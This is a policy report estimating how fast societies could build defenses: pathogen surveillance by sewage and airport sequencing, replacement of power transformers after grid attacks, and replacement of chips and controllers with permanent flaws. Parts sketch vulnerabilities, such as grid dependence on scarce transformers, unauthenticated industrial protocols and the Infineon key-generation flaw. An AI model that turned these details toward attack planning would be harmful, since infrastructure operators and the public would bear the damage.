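The CDC's National Wastewater Surveillance System covers about 42% of Americans, far more than CASPER, but it relies mostly on PCR tests for known germs. Congress has never given it a permanent budget. The federal government spent more than $500 million on it between 2021 and 2024, and by May 2026 it was running on unspent COVID-19 money, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). Senators from both parties supported a bill to expand the system. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) asked for $120 million for it in fiscal year 2027, and $175 million for the CDC's main genetic sequencing program, which ASM noted had just received its first increase since 2023.

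The Department of Homeland Security's BioWatch program is quicker but detects only known agents. It has about 600 air collectors in more than 30 areas and takes 12 to 36 hours to confirm a threat, according to Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report. It played no role in COVID-19. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that the United States still has no real-time system that combines sewage, hospital and genetic data. They recommend metagenomic sequencing at every American sewage site within five years, and a trust fund to pay for it without yearly budget fights.

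Airports may be the quickest place for the government to start, because the CDC already collects nasal swabs and aircraft wastewater from international travelers. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry, as part of a program called Biothreat Radar (CDC documents describe it only in outline). IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed a fuller version:

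| Samples | Yearly cost | Point of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports | $44 million | Before 0.015% of air travelers are infected |
| Aircraft wastewater at six airports | $10 million | Before 0.04% of air travelers are infected |
| Patients' respiratory samples that test negative for known germs | $26 million | Not given |

The $80 million annual total is about 24 cents per American. If travelers caught a disease at the same rate as everyone else, detection at 0.04% would come about four days before the 0.1% target, and detection at 0.015% about eight days before. If the disease started abroad, travelers could well catch it earlier than most Americans, which would make airport monitoring even more useful. IFP's detection figures come from simulations, so they need testing against real outbreaks.

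IFP thinks the whole system would take two to three years to build. AI labor could write the analysis software much faster, but the CDC would still have to hire samplers, contract with laboratories and gather enough data to know what is normal. Virus levels change with the seasons, so the CDC would have to sample a site through a winter to learn what is normal there in winter.

Britain has put more effort into sequencing patients. The Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust's *Respiratory Metagenomics Expansion Programme* (2025) is a contract to bring the method to 30 NHS sites. Doctors sequence samples from patients with severe respiratory infections, aiming to diagnose them within six hours, according to *UK announces early warning system for pandemics*. This helps the patient as well as the country, so hospitals have a reason to take part even when there is no pandemic. But if patients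 reach hospital a week after infection, a disease that doubles every three days will have spread fivefold by then, and people with a disease like HIV would not arrive for years.

The health security agency, UKHSA, also runs a pilot called mSCAPE that uses hospitals' metagenomic data to look for wider threats. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, describes a successful trial of this kind of analysis over the winter. It also describes a Biothreats Radar, separate from the similarly named American program, that combines existing data for 14 government departments and agencies. Officials used it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026, and the government plans to add data from air, hospital and sewage monitoring within a year.

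Most of the British funding goes to buildings. The government has announced £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centers, including £1 billion for one at Weybridge, and £15 million to develop and test ways to fill gaps in its defenses. The centers will give scientists better laboratories, but will take a long time to build and won't collect samples from the rest of the country.

### False alarms and blind spots

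More sequencing produces more false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one read pair in a billion, sequencing 80 billion read pairs a week would produce 80 false flags. If AI reviewers cleared 80% of those, people would have to check the other 16. An AI reviewer could also dismiss a real threat, so SecureBio will have to test the reviewers on engineered sequences as well as count the hours they save. SecureBio plans to attack its own system, with help from outside consultants, and to check whether its laboratory methods consistently miss any type of virus.

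Confirming a suspicious result by waiting for the next weekly sample would let infections grow fivefold. It is faster to design a PCR test for the suspicious sequence and run it on stored samples and samples from nearby sites. SecureBio is looking for ways to shorten confirmation. AI labor can design the test within minutes, but a laboratory still has to order the ingredients and show that the test works.

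Ordinary sequencing would probably miss mirror bacteria, because the enzymes that copy DNA in the laboratory don't work on mirror-image DNA. The plan suggests adding other methods, such as electron microscopy and protein analysis. It also argues that AI should eventually favor defenders here, since checking whether a sequence is dangerous ought to be easier than designing a dangerous one. That seems plausible for a complete genome, but a sewage sample may yield only a few fragments of the genome.

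Coverage is a bigger problem outside rich countries. The Brown University Pandemic Center counts more than 3,000 sewage monitoring sites in 58 countries, which leaves most countries with none, and many of those sites rely on PCR. An outbreak that starts in an unmonitored city and spreads for two weeks before the first infected traveler gives a sample will already have grown 25-fold. Governments must tell the WHO about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but nobody can force them to, and reporting an outbreak can cost a country trade and tourism.

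Privacy could limit coverage too. Sewage contains human DNA, and metagenomic sequencing reads some of it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider the risk low when a sample mixes the waste of a whole city, but higher for a single prison, campus or military base. They want laboratories to remove human sequences and the law to keep police, immigration officers and insurers away from the data. These rules also matter for coverage, because a town that distrusts the program can refuse to provide samples.

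### Whether anyone acts on an alarm

Officials can use an early warning when they already know what to do, as they do with measles. New Mexico, Oregon, Colorado and South Carolina have used sewage tests to help control recent measles outbreaks, and a positive result lets health departments send staff and start vaccination campaigns before many people fall ill. An unknown virus with no known patients would be much harder to respond to. Officials would have to decide whether to hand out masks or restrict travel based on a few hundred fragments of genetic material, and they would face blame if the virus turned out to be harmless.

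The start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how much time a government can lose after it knows about a threat. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that South Korea and the United States found their first cases on the same day, January 20, 2020. By mid-February, South Korea was running about 20,000 tests a day through public and private laboratories. American universities and companies could also make tests, but until late February the FDA didn't let them use those tests on patients without emergency authorization. The only authorized test, from the CDC, gave unreliable results because of contamination during manufacturing.

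Governments could avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance who makes each decision, how sure they need to be and what they can do. AI labor could draft the plan in an afternoon, but officials would still have to agree to it and practice it. The plan could save more time than the laboratory improvements. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold during a week of argument after the alarm, whereas cutting SecureBio's record of seven days to three would reduce them only 2.5-fold.

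## Power transformers and other grid equipment

Sequencing laboratories, vaccine plants and far-UVC lamps all need electricity, as do the hospitals and water systems that masked workers would keep running in a pandemic. An attacker who shut down a power grid for weeks would weaken most other defenses. Utilities can usually restore power within hours or days if their equipment is intact, but if an attack destroys large transformers, they may have to wait years for replacements.

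### What a large power transformer does

A transformer changes the voltage of an alternating current. In its simplest form it has two coils of copper wire around a steel core. Current in one coil magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in the other. If the second coil has ten times as many turns, it delivers ten times the voltage and a tenth of the current.

Grid operators need high voltages because a power line loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current. A line that carries the same power at 500,000 volts instead of 50,000 needs a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy. Transformers at power stations raise the voltage, and others near cities lower it. Engineers usually call a transformer large if it can handle at least 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes. A large transformer can weigh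 100 to 400 tons.

Manufacturers build almost every large transformer to order because sites differ in voltage, capacity, available space, the position of the connections and how strongly the transformer has to resist a sudden surge of current. A spare from one substation often doesn't fit another. The American grid has more than 80,000 types of transformer, including small ones, according to a Utility Dive report on a study by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president.

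Operators run the grid so that it can lose any one large component without a blackout. Suppose four 500-MVA transformers supply a city whose demand peaks at 1,400 megawatts. If one fails, the other three can still carry about 1,500 megawatts. If two fail, the city is 400 megawatts short at the peak, and the utility has to cut 29% of demand through rotating blackouts until it finds replacements or another route for the power.

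Circuit breakers protect transformers by cutting the current within a few hundredths of a second of a fault. High-voltage breakers are also specialized machines, and a substation can't run safely without them.

### How a factory builds one

The buyer writes a specification, collects bids and chooses a manufacturer, whose engineers then produce a detailed design for the buyer to approve. The factory also needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which workers cut into thin sheets and stack to form the transformer's core. Mills roll this iron-silicon alloy so that its crystals line up, which reduces the energy the core wastes as its magnetism reverses 120 times a second.

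Other workers wind paper-covered copper into coils, partly by hand, and fit them around the core. The paper absorbs water from the air, which weakens the insulation, so the factory dries the whole assembly under heat and vacuum for days before filling the tank with oil. Technicians then test it with artificial lightning strikes. If the insulation fails, the factory may have to take the unit apart and rewind a coil. Before shipping, workers usually drain the oil and remove the outer parts. The heaviest units travel on special railcars, of which North America has only a few dozen. At the substation, a crew reassembles the transformer, refills it and tests it again.

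The table gives a rough schedule for a unit ordered in the United States in 2025. The rows from detailed design to transport add up to 128 weeks, the average lead time that the research firm Wood Mackenzie found in mid-2025, according to Power Magazine. The way those weeks are divided among the rows is illustrative.

| Step | Weeks | What AI labor could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, bids and choice of manufacturer | 12 | Most of it |
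| Detailed design and approval | 10 | Nearly all of it |
| Waiting for a factory slot, steel and parts | 100 | Very little |
| Building the core, winding the coils, assembly | 12 | Scheduling |
| Drying and filling with oil | 2 | Almost nothing |
| Testing | 2 | Analysis of results |
| Transport | 2 | Routes and permits |
| Installation and final tests | 8 | Planning |

Design and specification take 22 of the 148 weeks, or 15%. If AI labor did both instantly, the utility would have its transformer in 126 weeks, 1.17 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the engineers could do the detailed design while the order waited for its factory slot, because AI labor would then save only the 12 weeks of specification and bidding.

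The physical work of building a large power transformer takes about 26 weeks, far less than the wait for a factory slot. A factory that had the steel and an approved design could deliver much sooner if it moved an order to the front of the line. In an emergency, the US government can legally require American manufacturers to do this. But the United States imports roughly four-fifths of its large power transformers, and it can't require foreign factories to do the same. Moving one order forward also delays the others, so this helps replace a few lost transformers but helps much less with a hundred.

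### Lead times and prices since 2019

Before the pandemic, a buyer could typically get a large power transformer in 12 to 14 months, according to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for the industry. In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, and CWIEME Berlin reports waits of up to five years in some cases in North America and Europe. In Wood Mackenzie's survey, the average wait for transformers that connect power stations to the grid was 144 weeks.

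Delivery times are longest for the highest-voltage equipment. High-voltage circuit breakers take two to three years to arrive in Europe and North America, about twice as long as in 2019, according to Power Peak Digest's summary of a report by the research firm Rystad Energy. Switchgear, the broader category of equipment that switches and protects circuits, averaged 44 weeks in mid-2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

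| Equipment | 2019 or just before the pandemic | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 12–14 months | About 29 months on average in mid-2025 |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | About 12–18 months | 24–36 months |
| Small distribution transformers | 3–6 months | 12–24 months or more in 2024 |

The figures for small transformers, which serve a street or a building, come from the Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative*.

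Power transformer prices have also risen, by 77% since 2019 according to Wood Mackenzie and by 79% in the United States according to BloombergNEF figures cited by Megaproject. A unit that cost $5 million in 2019 would now cost almost $9 million. Expensive steel and copper explain only part of the increase. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that manufacturers' profit margins on power transformers have quadrupled. High-voltage breakers are much cheaper than transformers. Rystad reports that grid equipment overall still costs more than it did before 2020.

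According to Rystad, lead times and prices are beginning to ease in some places as manufacturers expand and buyers turn to Turkey, China, South Korea and India. Buyers in the Asia-Pacific region wait only about 12 months for a large transformer, which suggests that most of the American delay comes from the queue, not from the time needed to build one. Buying from Asia would shorten the wait, but tariffs raise the price, and the American government distrusts some Chinese equipment and once diverted a new Chinese-made transformer to a national laboratory for inspection.

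### Why factories can't catch up

For decades electricity demand in rich countries grew slowly, so manufacturers had little reason to add capacity. To expand, they now need engineers who can handle custom designs and machines that, according to Megaproject, can take two to four years to obtain. Skilled winders are also scarce, because a worker may need years of practice before a factory lets them wind the largest coils. AI labor can help train winders and check their work with cameras, but trainees still have to wind coils to learn.

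Steel supply also limits transformer production. Only one American mill makes grain-oriented electrical steel, according to Tuddenham (2026), *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. A new transformer factory without a steel supplier would have to wait for steel along with existing buyers.

American demand for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie, and demand for large substation transformers rose by 116%. Utilities are replacing old equipment while developers connect solar farms, wind farms and data centers. The firm estimated that the supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025.

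In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the present amount, mainly because of AI. Its annual outlook says that delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment are among the limits on this growth. The agency also warned that AI hardware is disrupting equipment supply chains (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts (Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). If each site drew its power through 250-MVA transformers and kept one spare for every two in use, those sites alone would need about 300 transformers.

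Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University modeled how this could affect American supply. In their high-demand case, the country is almost 15% short of transformers and 30% short of other critical grid equipment over the next four years. Data centers account for up to two-thirds of the gap. If trade disruption also cuts materials from unstable partners by up to 70%, the transformer gap grows to about 25%. If demand grows only modestly, there are enough transformers, but the other equipment is still 16% short.

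Utilities have to outbid data center developers who can pay extra for speed, according to Dvorkin in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). AI growth therefore directly hinders defense, because the companies that build the systems an attacker might use are competing for the equipment a utility would need after an attack. But their money also pays for new factories, so the competition should matter less once those open.

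### How quickly utilities recovered from real losses

On April 16, 2013, gunmen cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation, outside San Jose, California, and fired more than 100 rifle rounds into it. They punctured the cooling systems of 17 transformers, which leaked about 52,000 gallons of oil, overheated and shut down. The utility, PG&E, sent power along other routes and avoided a blackout. Repairs took 27 days and cost about $15 million.

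PG&E recovered quickly from the Metcalf attack because the bullets had mostly spared the transformers' cores and coils, so crews could patch the radiators and refill the oil. If even a few transformers had needed replacing, PG&E would have had to find compatible spares or wait about a year for new ones, given lead times then. The attack provides little evidence about what would happen if explosives destroyed the transformers.

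Russia began attacking Ukraine's grid systematically in October 2022. By April 2023 it had damaged or destroyed 42 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held territory, according to the United Nations Development Programme. Ukrainians lived with rolling blackouts through the winter, but by mid-February the grid could usually meet demand again, and in April the country resumed exporting electricity.

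That recovery took about four months, much less than the wait for new transformers. Crews repaired damaged units and rerouted power, and the grid company had spares in storage. Ukraine had also inherited a grid built for a larger economy, and the war had reduced demand by about a third. These advantages would be hard for another country to copy. Few donors had compatible units, because many Ukrainian transformers work at 330,000 or 750,000 volts, while most of the European Union uses 400,000 or 220,000. Lithuania, which also uses 330,000 volts, sent one of its own transformers, which weighed almost 200 tons.

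The grid company later built concrete shelters around dozens of transformers to protect them from drones. Concrete and steel are much easier to obtain than transformers. American regulators made a similar choice after Metcalf, and since 2014 they have required utilities to identify their most critical substations and plan how to protect them. Within months, a utility can build a wall that blocks a gunman's view of the radiators, though it would do little against a heavy missile.

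### Spare pools and a national reserve

A compatible spare is the quickest replacement, taking 10 weeks to transport and install in the schedule above, compared with 148 weeks for a new order. American utilities have shared spares since 2006 through a program that requires members to sell them to one another if a terrorist attack leads the president to declare an emergency. Some also pay a company called Grid Assurance to keep spares in warehouses.

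Smaller utilities often can't afford to keep spares. GAO reported that a large transformer can cost up to $10 million, plus hundreds of thousands of dollars to move. GAO recommended that the Department of Energy write plans to ensure adequate reserves, including ways to bring smaller utilities into the sharing programs.

A national reserve would help utilities that have no spares. A hundred units at $10 million each would cost $1 billion, but if the government ordered them today at the 2025 average lead time, they would arrive in the spring of 2029. Officials and companies also told GAO that a federal stock could worsen the shortage, because utilities couldn't install the transformers held in storage. Transformers come in many different designs, so it is hard to know which hundred to buy.

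NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) proposed a "virtual" reserve, which Utility Dive compared to farm price supports. The government would promise to buy transformers when private demand fell below a set level, then sell them later when prices were high. If the level were 300 units a year and utilities bought 260, the government would buy 40. This would limit factory owners' losses in a slump, making them more willing to expand. But in a shortage, private buyers would take more than 300, so the government would buy none and the reserve would stay empty. The plan could therefore increase future production without stocking any spares before the next attack.

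NIAC's seven recommendations also covered federal money for factories, better demand forecasts, longer commitments from buyers, standard designs and a larger workforce. A slide presentation by the Department of Energy (2024) repeated several of them, but the virtual reserve has made little progress. The Congressional Research Service's later report, *Electricity Distribution Transformers*, still lists it as an option for Congress. In September 2026 the department committed $1.9 billion to 31 grid projects, but Tuddenham says they aim to get more power out of existing lines.

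### Standard designs and new factories

Standard designs would let one spare cover many sites. A utility with 12 transformers of 12 different designs needs 12 spares to be sure of replacing any one of them, but only three if the transformers share three designs. But a standard unit may waste more energy or take up more space than one designed for the site. Utilities have also specified their own designs for generations.

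AI labor could help more with standardization than with any other part of the problem. AI systems could compare thousands of sites, find the smallest set of designs that fits most of them, and simulate how each design would behave during a fault. Engineers would then have to persuade utilities to accept the designs, and each new design would still need a prototype and tests.

In a 2012 test, the Department of Homeland Security and its partners used a modular design that split one large transformer into three lighter units. They drove the units from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in less than six days. An ordinary replacement would have taken months, even with a spare available. The units had taken years to develop, so the speed came from building them beforehand.

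New factories will take longer to help. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Hitachi Energy plans to spend $528 million on a plant in Mississippi, with construction starting in late 2026 and production in 2029. The plant will make units of 10 to 160 MVA at up to 230,000 volts, so it won't make the largest transformers on the grid. The company is also building a Virginia factory for larger units, which it expects to open in 2028.

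Dvorkin and Yao also suggest ways to stretch the existing supply, such as recycling materials from retired units and using cheap sensors to monitor loads. AI labor is well suited to this work. Software that reads the sensors could warn months ahead that a transformer is failing, or show that an old one can safely carry more power for a few hours. Utilities would then need fewer new units, though this wouldn't replace any that an attacker destroyed.

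### Whether a mass loss is likely enough to plan for

In 2014 The Wall Street Journal reported a federal analysis that found that losing nine of the 55,000 substations in the United States on a hot day could black out most of the country. A wide blackout can be short, so this finding alone does not show that the country could lose power for a year or more, although people often cite it as evidence of that. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and most had it back within two days because the equipment was intact. To cause a long blackout, an attacker would have to destroy many transformers at separate sites faster than utilities could replace or bypass them.

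No attacker other than a state at war has come close to that. Cyberattacks have done less lasting damage than gunfire, and after the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, operators restored power within hours. Estimates of the danger from solar storms and high-altitude nuclear explosions, which can overheat transformers by driving currents through long power lines, have also fallen. In 2008 a National Academies report cited an estimate that a severe solar storm could put more than 300 large American transformers at risk. In 2017 the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, estimated that the slow phase of a nuclear pulse would put between 3 and 14 at risk of overheating. The two estimates cover different events, and utilities have an interest in a low number, but the gap is large enough to make the older figure doubtful.

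Ordinary failures do more damage in the meantime. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power stations and gas wells froze while the large transformers kept working. More than four million homes lost power, at least 246 people died, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. Similar freezes had hit the state in 1989 and 2011. Over the past 40 years, a dollar spent protecting power stations from cold would therefore probably have done more good than a dollar spent on spare transformers. Even in Ukraine, Russia's attacks in the spring of 2024 did their worst damage to power stations, which spare transformers could not replace.

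A reserve could still be worth having, because it would cost far less than a long blackout. Suppose an attack left ten million Americans with rolling blackouts that cut their economic output by a quarter. At about $90,000 of output per person per year, that would cost $56 billion every three months. A $1 billion reserve that shortened the blackouts by three months would save more than it cost, on average, if the chance of such an attack during its 40-year life were above about 1.8%, or roughly one in 2,200 each year. Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance is higher or lower than that. Drones have made such attacks easier than they were in 2013, which is a reason to expect the chance to rise.

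The stronger objection is that using scarce factory slots for a hundred transformers could leave utilities running old units until they fail. The money matters less, because $1 billion would be only 0.1 percent of the roughly $1 trillion of investment that JPMorganChase estimates the American grid needs through 2035. The government could avoid most of the harm to utilities by booking production at the factories that open in 2028 and 2029, which would also give their owners a guaranteed customer.

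Until then, utilities could keep usable transformers that they would otherwise scrap. In 1989 a solar storm wrecked a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The plant was running again in about six weeks because its owner found a spare from a canceled nuclear plant.

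## Replacing vulnerable chips and controllers

Small computers control the breakers in a substation, the pumps in a waterworks and the valves in a chemical plant. A patch can fix most software flaws in these computers. But some flaws are in the chip itself, or in a device whose maker has stopped issuing updates. The owner may be able to work around such a flaw by accepting slower performance. Otherwise somebody has to make, deliver and install a replacement, as with a transformer.

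### Why some flaws are permanent

When a device starts, its processor first runs a short program from read-only memory. This program checks that the next piece of software carries the maker's digital signature, and that software checks the piece after it. An attacker who can subvert the first program can load altered software despite the later checks. The manufacturer builds this first program into the chip, so nobody can rewrite it afterward. Some chips have fuses that engineers can program later to change a few instructions, according to MITRE's *Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code*, an entry in a public catalog of design weaknesses. But the fuses have room for only a few small patches, and some of the code that checks those patches is permanent too.

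The security company Kaspersky (2026) found a flaw of this kind in seven series of Qualcomm chips, which are used in phones, cars and industrial devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* describes another, which will last as long as the affected phones do, although Apple's later chips don't have it. Both attacks require physical access to the device, so AI labor can't spread them across millions of phones. Flaws that an attacker can reach over a network are much more urgent.

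Some hardware flaws, including one in computer memory, have a workaround. Memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, and reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in neighboring rows. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, used this to change bits in all 15 of the SK Hynix memory modules they tested, which dated from 2021 to 2024. They took control of a PC in as little as 109 seconds. An attacker must first run a program on the target machine, which a paying customer can do on a shared cloud server.

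Memory modules can't be updated. Refreshing their charges three times as often stopped the attack in the researchers' tests but reduced performance by 8.4%, according to SecurityWeek. A company with 1,000 fully loaded servers would need about 84 more to do the same work. It could avoid adding servers by buying new memory modules that count how often programs open each row.

### Two flaws in Infineon's security chips

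A full fix is possible when the chip has a second way of doing the same job. Estonia's identity cards had a second way in 2017, when researchers found a flaw in their chips, made by the German company Infineon.

The cards used a method called RSA, which starts from two secret prime numbers and publishes their product. The method is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. To save time, Infineon's software built each prime p from a formula:

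p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a fixed number, the product of the first 126 primes for a common key size, and only k and a are random. An attacker can guess a and then use a known algorithm to find k. Trying every a would take about 2²⁵⁴ attempts, but the researchers found a shortcut that cuts this to about 2³⁴, or 17 billion. Breaking one key would then take about 140 years on one processor and cost about $1,000 in electricity, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by the Estonian security company Cybernetica. A thousand processors could do it in about seven weeks.

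At least a billion chips worldwide had the flaw, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). About 800,000 of them were in Estonian identity cards, which people used for online banking, public services and legally binding signatures.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 30, 2017 | Researchers warn the Estonian authorities |
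| October 25 | The authorities release a software update |
| November 3 | Police suspend the electronic certificates of 760,000 cards |
| November 6 | 120,000 cards have the update |
| December 8 | About 330,000 have it |
| End of March 2018 | 494,000 have it, about 95% of the cards in electronic use |

The update switched the cards from RSA to elliptic curves, another kind of cryptography that the chip already supported. Preparing it took eight weeks, mostly spent writing and testing software, and AI labor could have shortened much of that. Cybernetica estimated that new cards would have taken at least a year, because officials would have had to choose a chip, certify it, buy the cards and hand them out. At a hypothetical €25 each, 800,000 cards would have cost €20 million.

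Police offices would have been a bottleneck even if the cards had been ready. In the first 13 days they updated about 28,000 cards in person, according to RIA's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated*. At that rate, serving 800,000 people would have taken just over a year, though the offices later extended their hours. Remote updating was much faster because Estonia had already built the system for it, but it struggled at first with so many cards at once.

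The second Infineon flaw had no such remedy for most owners. Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that the running time of Infineon's elliptic-curve software varied slightly with secret numbers. An attacker could work out a chip's secret key by measuring its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations. It affected the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are. Its maker, Yubico, put different software into new keys from May 2024, but nobody can update the older ones (Biometric Update, *Side channel vulnerability found in legacy YubiKey firmware*).

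Replacing the older keys isn't urgent for most people. An attacker needs the key itself, expensive equipment and technical skill, and Roche still considers an affected key safer than none. A company with 10,000 employees and two keys each would pay about $1 million for new ones at $50 apiece. That might make sense for a defense contractor, but most other companies could replace only their administrators' keys.

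Infineon confirmed that it had a tested patch 14 weeks after Roche's first report, according to dates in SC Media. The patch had still not passed certification in September 2024, as far as NinjaLab, Roche's company, knew. AI labor could write such a patch in a day, and certification and replacement would then account for almost all of the delay.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The American government wants equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of the country's telephone networks because it considers the equipment a security risk, whether or not anyone has found a specific flaw. A law passed in March 2020 led to a program to reimburse small carriers for replacing it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began taking applications in October 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

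The approved costs came to $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, or 38%. Some carriers put off work because they didn't know whether they would get the rest. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The carriers received their first payments from the borrowed money in May 2025 and had one year to finish.

By June 2026, carriers had finished 53 of the 126 projects, or 42%, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). In December they had finished only 13 (Broadband Breakfast, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress*, 2026). At that pace, they would finish the other 73 around May 2027, more than seven years after the law. It could take longer, because the remaining projects may well be the hardest. An average project costs just under $40 million.

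The FCC asked carriers what was holding them up:

| Cause of delay | Share of carriers, December 2025 report | Share of carriers, June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Late or scarce equipment | 17% | 35% |
| Shortage of workers | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and access to sites | Not given | 11% |

AI labor could help with permits and planning routes for tower crews. Claims processing is also mostly paperwork, but FCC reviewers already took only about 14 days per claim in early 2026, down from 28 a year earlier. The longest avoidable delay was the funding gap, which lasted four years from the first appropriation. The FCC has since repaid the loan, partly with money from an auction of radio frequencies, according to RBR's *FCC Repays Big Treasury Loan Following Auction Success*, so Congress could have closed the gap much earlier at little lasting cost.

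### Unsupported devices at the network edge

Makers of edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and remote-login gateways, eventually stop looking for flaws and issuing updates. An unsupported device may work for years, but any flaw found in it stays unfixed. In *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), American and British agencies warned that foreign governments' hackers use such devices to break into networks and stay there.

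In February 2026 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to remove these devices. Agencies had three months to list the ones they owned and have until February 2027 to replace those whose support had already ended. They have 18 months to deal with the rest, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. These deadlines are far shorter than the telecom program's because replacements are already on the market.

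Much of the work of replacing a device is in the changeover. Before each switch, a team has to copy the old device's access rules to the new one, test them and arrange an outage. Suppose an agency has 400 unsupported devices, each costs $15,000 to replace, and a team can replace four a week. Replacing them all would cost $6 million and take one team 100 weeks, so the agency would need two teams to finish within a year. AI labor could translate and test the rules in minutes. If that doubled the pace to eight devices a week, one team could finish in 50 weeks.

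CISA advises installing the maker's last update while waiting for a replacement, though that update won't fix newer flaws. Waiting can be too dangerous when attackers are already exploiting a device. *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices*, an earlier CISA emergency order, required agencies to disconnect their unsupported Cisco firewalls. CISA also urges other organizations to replace old edge devices, but its orders don't bind hospitals, small firms or most water companies.

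### Industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller is a rugged computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as motors and valves. Companies replace office computers every three to seven years but keep industrial devices for 10 to 30, according to Smart Industry's *‘Legacy’ cyber risk*.

Many of these devices communicate without authentication, so nothing in a message proves who sent it. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks and defenses, lists the common protocols Modbus and EtherNet/IP among those with this weakness. An attacker who gets onto the plant's network can send a command to open a valve, and the controller will carry it out. Patching the controller's other software would not prevent this, because the controller is working as designed.

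*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to look for controllers reachable from the internet. In one family of Rockwell Automation controllers, it found about 1,200 whose old software apparently lets an attacker run programs on them remotely. Their owners could fix this by updating the software or taking the controllers off the internet, but the controllers would still lack authentication.

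According to CISA guidance reported by MeriTalk, engineers designed secure versions of the industrial protocols more than twenty years ago, but cost, complexity and fear of outages have slowed their adoption. More design work by AI would therefore have changed little. Owners need equipment that supports the secure versions and a chance to install it.

Like patches, new controllers usually have to wait for a planned shutdown. Suppose a plant has 60 controllers and shuts down every two years, with the next shutdown a year away. If engineers can replace and test 15 controllers each time, they will finish at the fourth shutdown, seven years from now. Much of the preparation is rewriting old control programs for the new model and testing them on a simulator. If AI labor let the engineers replace 30 per shutdown, they would still have to wait a year to begin, but they would finish in three years.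 That saves four years, far more than AI labor saved on the mask factory, because careful preparation lets engineers replace more controllers in the few days when the plant is idle.

### How long a new chip takes

A replacement device often needs a corrected chip. A factory makes chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by adding and etching layers in hundreds of steps. Each layer has to follow the one below it, so a second production line makes more wafers but doesn't finish any of them sooner. Below is a rough schedule for correcting a small security chip.

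| Step | Weeks | What AI labor could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting and checking the design | 20 | Most of it |
| Making the masks that print the pattern | 4 | Very little |
| Processing the wafers | 13 | Very little |
| Packaging and testing | 6 | Analysis of results |
| Qualification | 10 | Planning and analysis |
| Security certification | 26 | Documents and some of the analysis |

Qualification often includes running sample chips hot for 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to imitate years of use. The whole schedule takes 79 weeks. If AI labor made the design instant and cut certification to 10 weeks, the schedule would take 43 weeks, making it 1.8 times as fast. This speedup is larger than for transformers or vaccines because design and evaluation take up more of the schedule. The most advanced chips need more than a thousand processing steps, which can take five months.

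A mistake found only after production requires another round of masks, wafers and packaging, which takes 23 weeks in this schedule, so AI labor could save the most time by finding mistakes beforehand. Google researchers reported in 2021 that an AI system could lay out the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took experts months, although other researchers dispute the comparison. Checking may matter more for security than layout does. The program in read-only memory is short enough for AI systems to examine line by line, and perhaps to prove correct, before manufacturing makes it permanent.

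AI systems will also uncover old flaws. If some of these are permanent flaws in chips already in billions of devices, owners will have much more to replace, and the replacements will take almost as long as before. Researchers should still look for them, since attackers will, but manufacturers need time to prepare before anyone publishes the details.

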